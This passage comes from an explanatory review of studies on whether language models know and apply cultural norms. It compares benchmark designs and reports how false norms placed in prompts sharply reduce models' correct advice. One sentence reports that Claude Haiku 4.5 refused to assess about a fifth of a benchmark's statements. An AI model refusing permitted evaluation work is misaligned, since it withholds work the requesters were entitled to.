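The strict model passes the check on fewer norms but scores much higher on the scenes, even though it is no better at applying the norms and its J is slightly lower. GPT-5.2's lead may have a similar explanation. It may also have rejected some true statements for good reasons, since many norms run to several sentences and a careful reader could object to one of those sentences.

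A comparison within each model is more convincing. *CultureForest* compared scenes for which a model recognised at least two of the three norms with scenes for which it recognised one or none. The top models did better when they recognised more of the norms. Among the Qwen3.5 models, this made almost no difference for the two smallest (0.8 and 2 billion parameters) but a clear difference from 4 billion upwards. This suggests that small models can recognise a norm in a plain statement without being able to apply it.

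Putting the three norms in the prompt helped too, though it didn't change the order of the top models. Rao and colleagues found something similar with their etiquette stories. Even when the prompt contained the relevant rule, the best models were right less than 82% of the time, compared with more than 95% for people. Much of that gap came from stories in which the rule didn't apply.

Models can also judge a scene correctly without knowing most of its norms. In one scene about Nepal, a foreign businessperson asks for a lower price after a senior manager has formally confirmed the deal. One of the scene's three norms is that people should not push for further concessions once both sides have agreed. Claude Sonnet 4 called the behaviour inappropriate, although it had passed the knowledge check for at most one of the three norms. It reasoned that reopening a confirmed agreement would look like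 bad faith in most business cultures, which is sensible but requires no knowledge of Nepal.

### Does classifying a norm predict how a model responds to errors?

Liang and colleagues gave their 21 models two tasks and compared the results. The models classified norms as universal or culture-specific, and they responded to the false statements that GPT-5.5 wrote. GPT-5.5 also graded the responses. It labelled a response "harmful" if the model accepted the statement, or objected but then gave wrong information of its own.

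Models' accuracy in classifying the norms was almost unrelated to their ability to avoid harmful responses, with a correlation of 0.09. Six Llama and Mistral models classified at least 97% of the norms correctly but gave harmful responses to 40% to 42% of the statements. GPT-4.1 classified only 77.1% correctly but had a lower harmful rate, 38.3%. Liang and colleagues conclude that correctly classifying how widely a norm applies doesn't lead a model to enforce it.

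The main problem with this conclusion is that the test contains no true statements. A model that called every statement "Inaccurate" would avoid most harmful responses, as long as it added no errors of its own. A low harmful rate therefore doesn't distinguish a model that recognised the errors from one that objected to most statements.

Models that more often answered "no" when asked about a norm's actual source country also tended to give fewer harmful responses. The correlation is −0.35, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to assess about a fifth of the statements. This would be expected if some models say "no" more readily than others, but with 20 models it could easily be due to chance.

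Results also vary widely by type of statement. OpenAI's o3-mini gave harmful responses to 5.7% of the statements that present a local custom as a duty for everyone, 49.0% of those that present a universal norm as local, and 44.1% of those that move a custom to a neighbouring country. The first type is the most clearly false, while the other two often contain something true.

A correlation between models wouldn't show whether a model responds better to errors about the norms it classifies correctly than to errors about the others. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how a model classifies each norm with how it responds to errors about that norm.

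### What happens when the prompt contains a false norm?

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *The Culture Within*, with 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries. They took the norms from the Cultural Atlas, the guide that *CultureForest* and Rao and colleagues also used. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model is asked what the host should do with it. According to the guide, Indonesians don't open gifts straight away.

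The models either chose between putting the gift aside and opening it immediately, or gave advice in their own words. Two other language models then judged whether the advice followed the norm. In some prompts, Arif and colleagues added a false norm, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving."

| Share of answers that follow the real norm | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
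| Two options, no country named | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Two options, country named | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Own advice, no country named | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Own advice, country named | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Own advice, country named and false norm added | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The first row shows a weakness of tests with ready-made answers. Without being told which country the scenario was about, the models chose the right one of two options at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Naming the country added only 6 to 11 points, but it added 14 to 23 when the models wrote their own advice. Most of the score with two options therefore came from something other than knowledge of the country, such as general politeness or the wording of the options.

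The last row shows how easily a false norm changes the advice. Missing knowledge of the real norms can't be the only cause, because the models often dropped answers they had got right before. In scenarios where a model gave good advice when told only the country, Llama kept to the real norm 26% of the time after it was shown the false one, Gemma 24% and Qwen 52%.

Arif and colleagues also found that the models still contained the right knowledge when a false norm in the prompt overrode it. A language model builds its answer in layers, each of which can draw on earlier words in the prompt. The researchers blocked Llama and Gemma from drawing on the words of the false norm. On a sample of scenarios that the models had got right when given only the country, this raised the share of good advice from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma. In Qwen, where this method doesn't work, they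 overwrote the model's internal record of the norm instead, and the share rose from 53% to 93%.

How the prompt presented the false norm mattered even more than the choice of model. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, all three models kept to the real norm in less than 8% of cases. When the prompt attributed it to hearsay, the figures rose to 31% for Llama, 45% for Gemma and 86% for Qwen. When the user expressed doubt about the false norm, the figures were 43%, 60% and 91%.

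This matters for true-or-false tests because asking "Is this true or false?" invites a model to doubt the statement. A model might correctly reject the statement that Indonesians open gifts immediately, but follow it when a user's message includes it as background information. Arif and colleagues didn't ask their models true-or-false questions about these norms, so their results don't show how often this happens. But the effect of a user's doubt suggests that true-or-false tests will make some models look harder to mislead than they are in ordinary use.

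A model isn't always wrong to follow a norm in the prompt. A user may know that one family in Jakarta opens presents at the party, while the Cultural Atlas describes only what is usual in Indonesia as a whole. The three models are also fairly small, and larger ones may follow false norms less often.

Training Llama on more cultural knowledge made its advice worse when the prompt contained a false norm. Arif and colleagues trained it on good answers to scenarios that named only the country. Its share of good advice for new scenarios from the same countries rose from 58.6% to 70.4%, but with a false norm in the prompt, the share fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. Adding training examples that corrected false norms raised the latter share to 85.4%, and it reached a similar level for countries left out of the training. The model also became slightly less likely to follow true norms. With a true norm in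 the prompt, its share of good advice fell from 93.3% before training to 86.9%.
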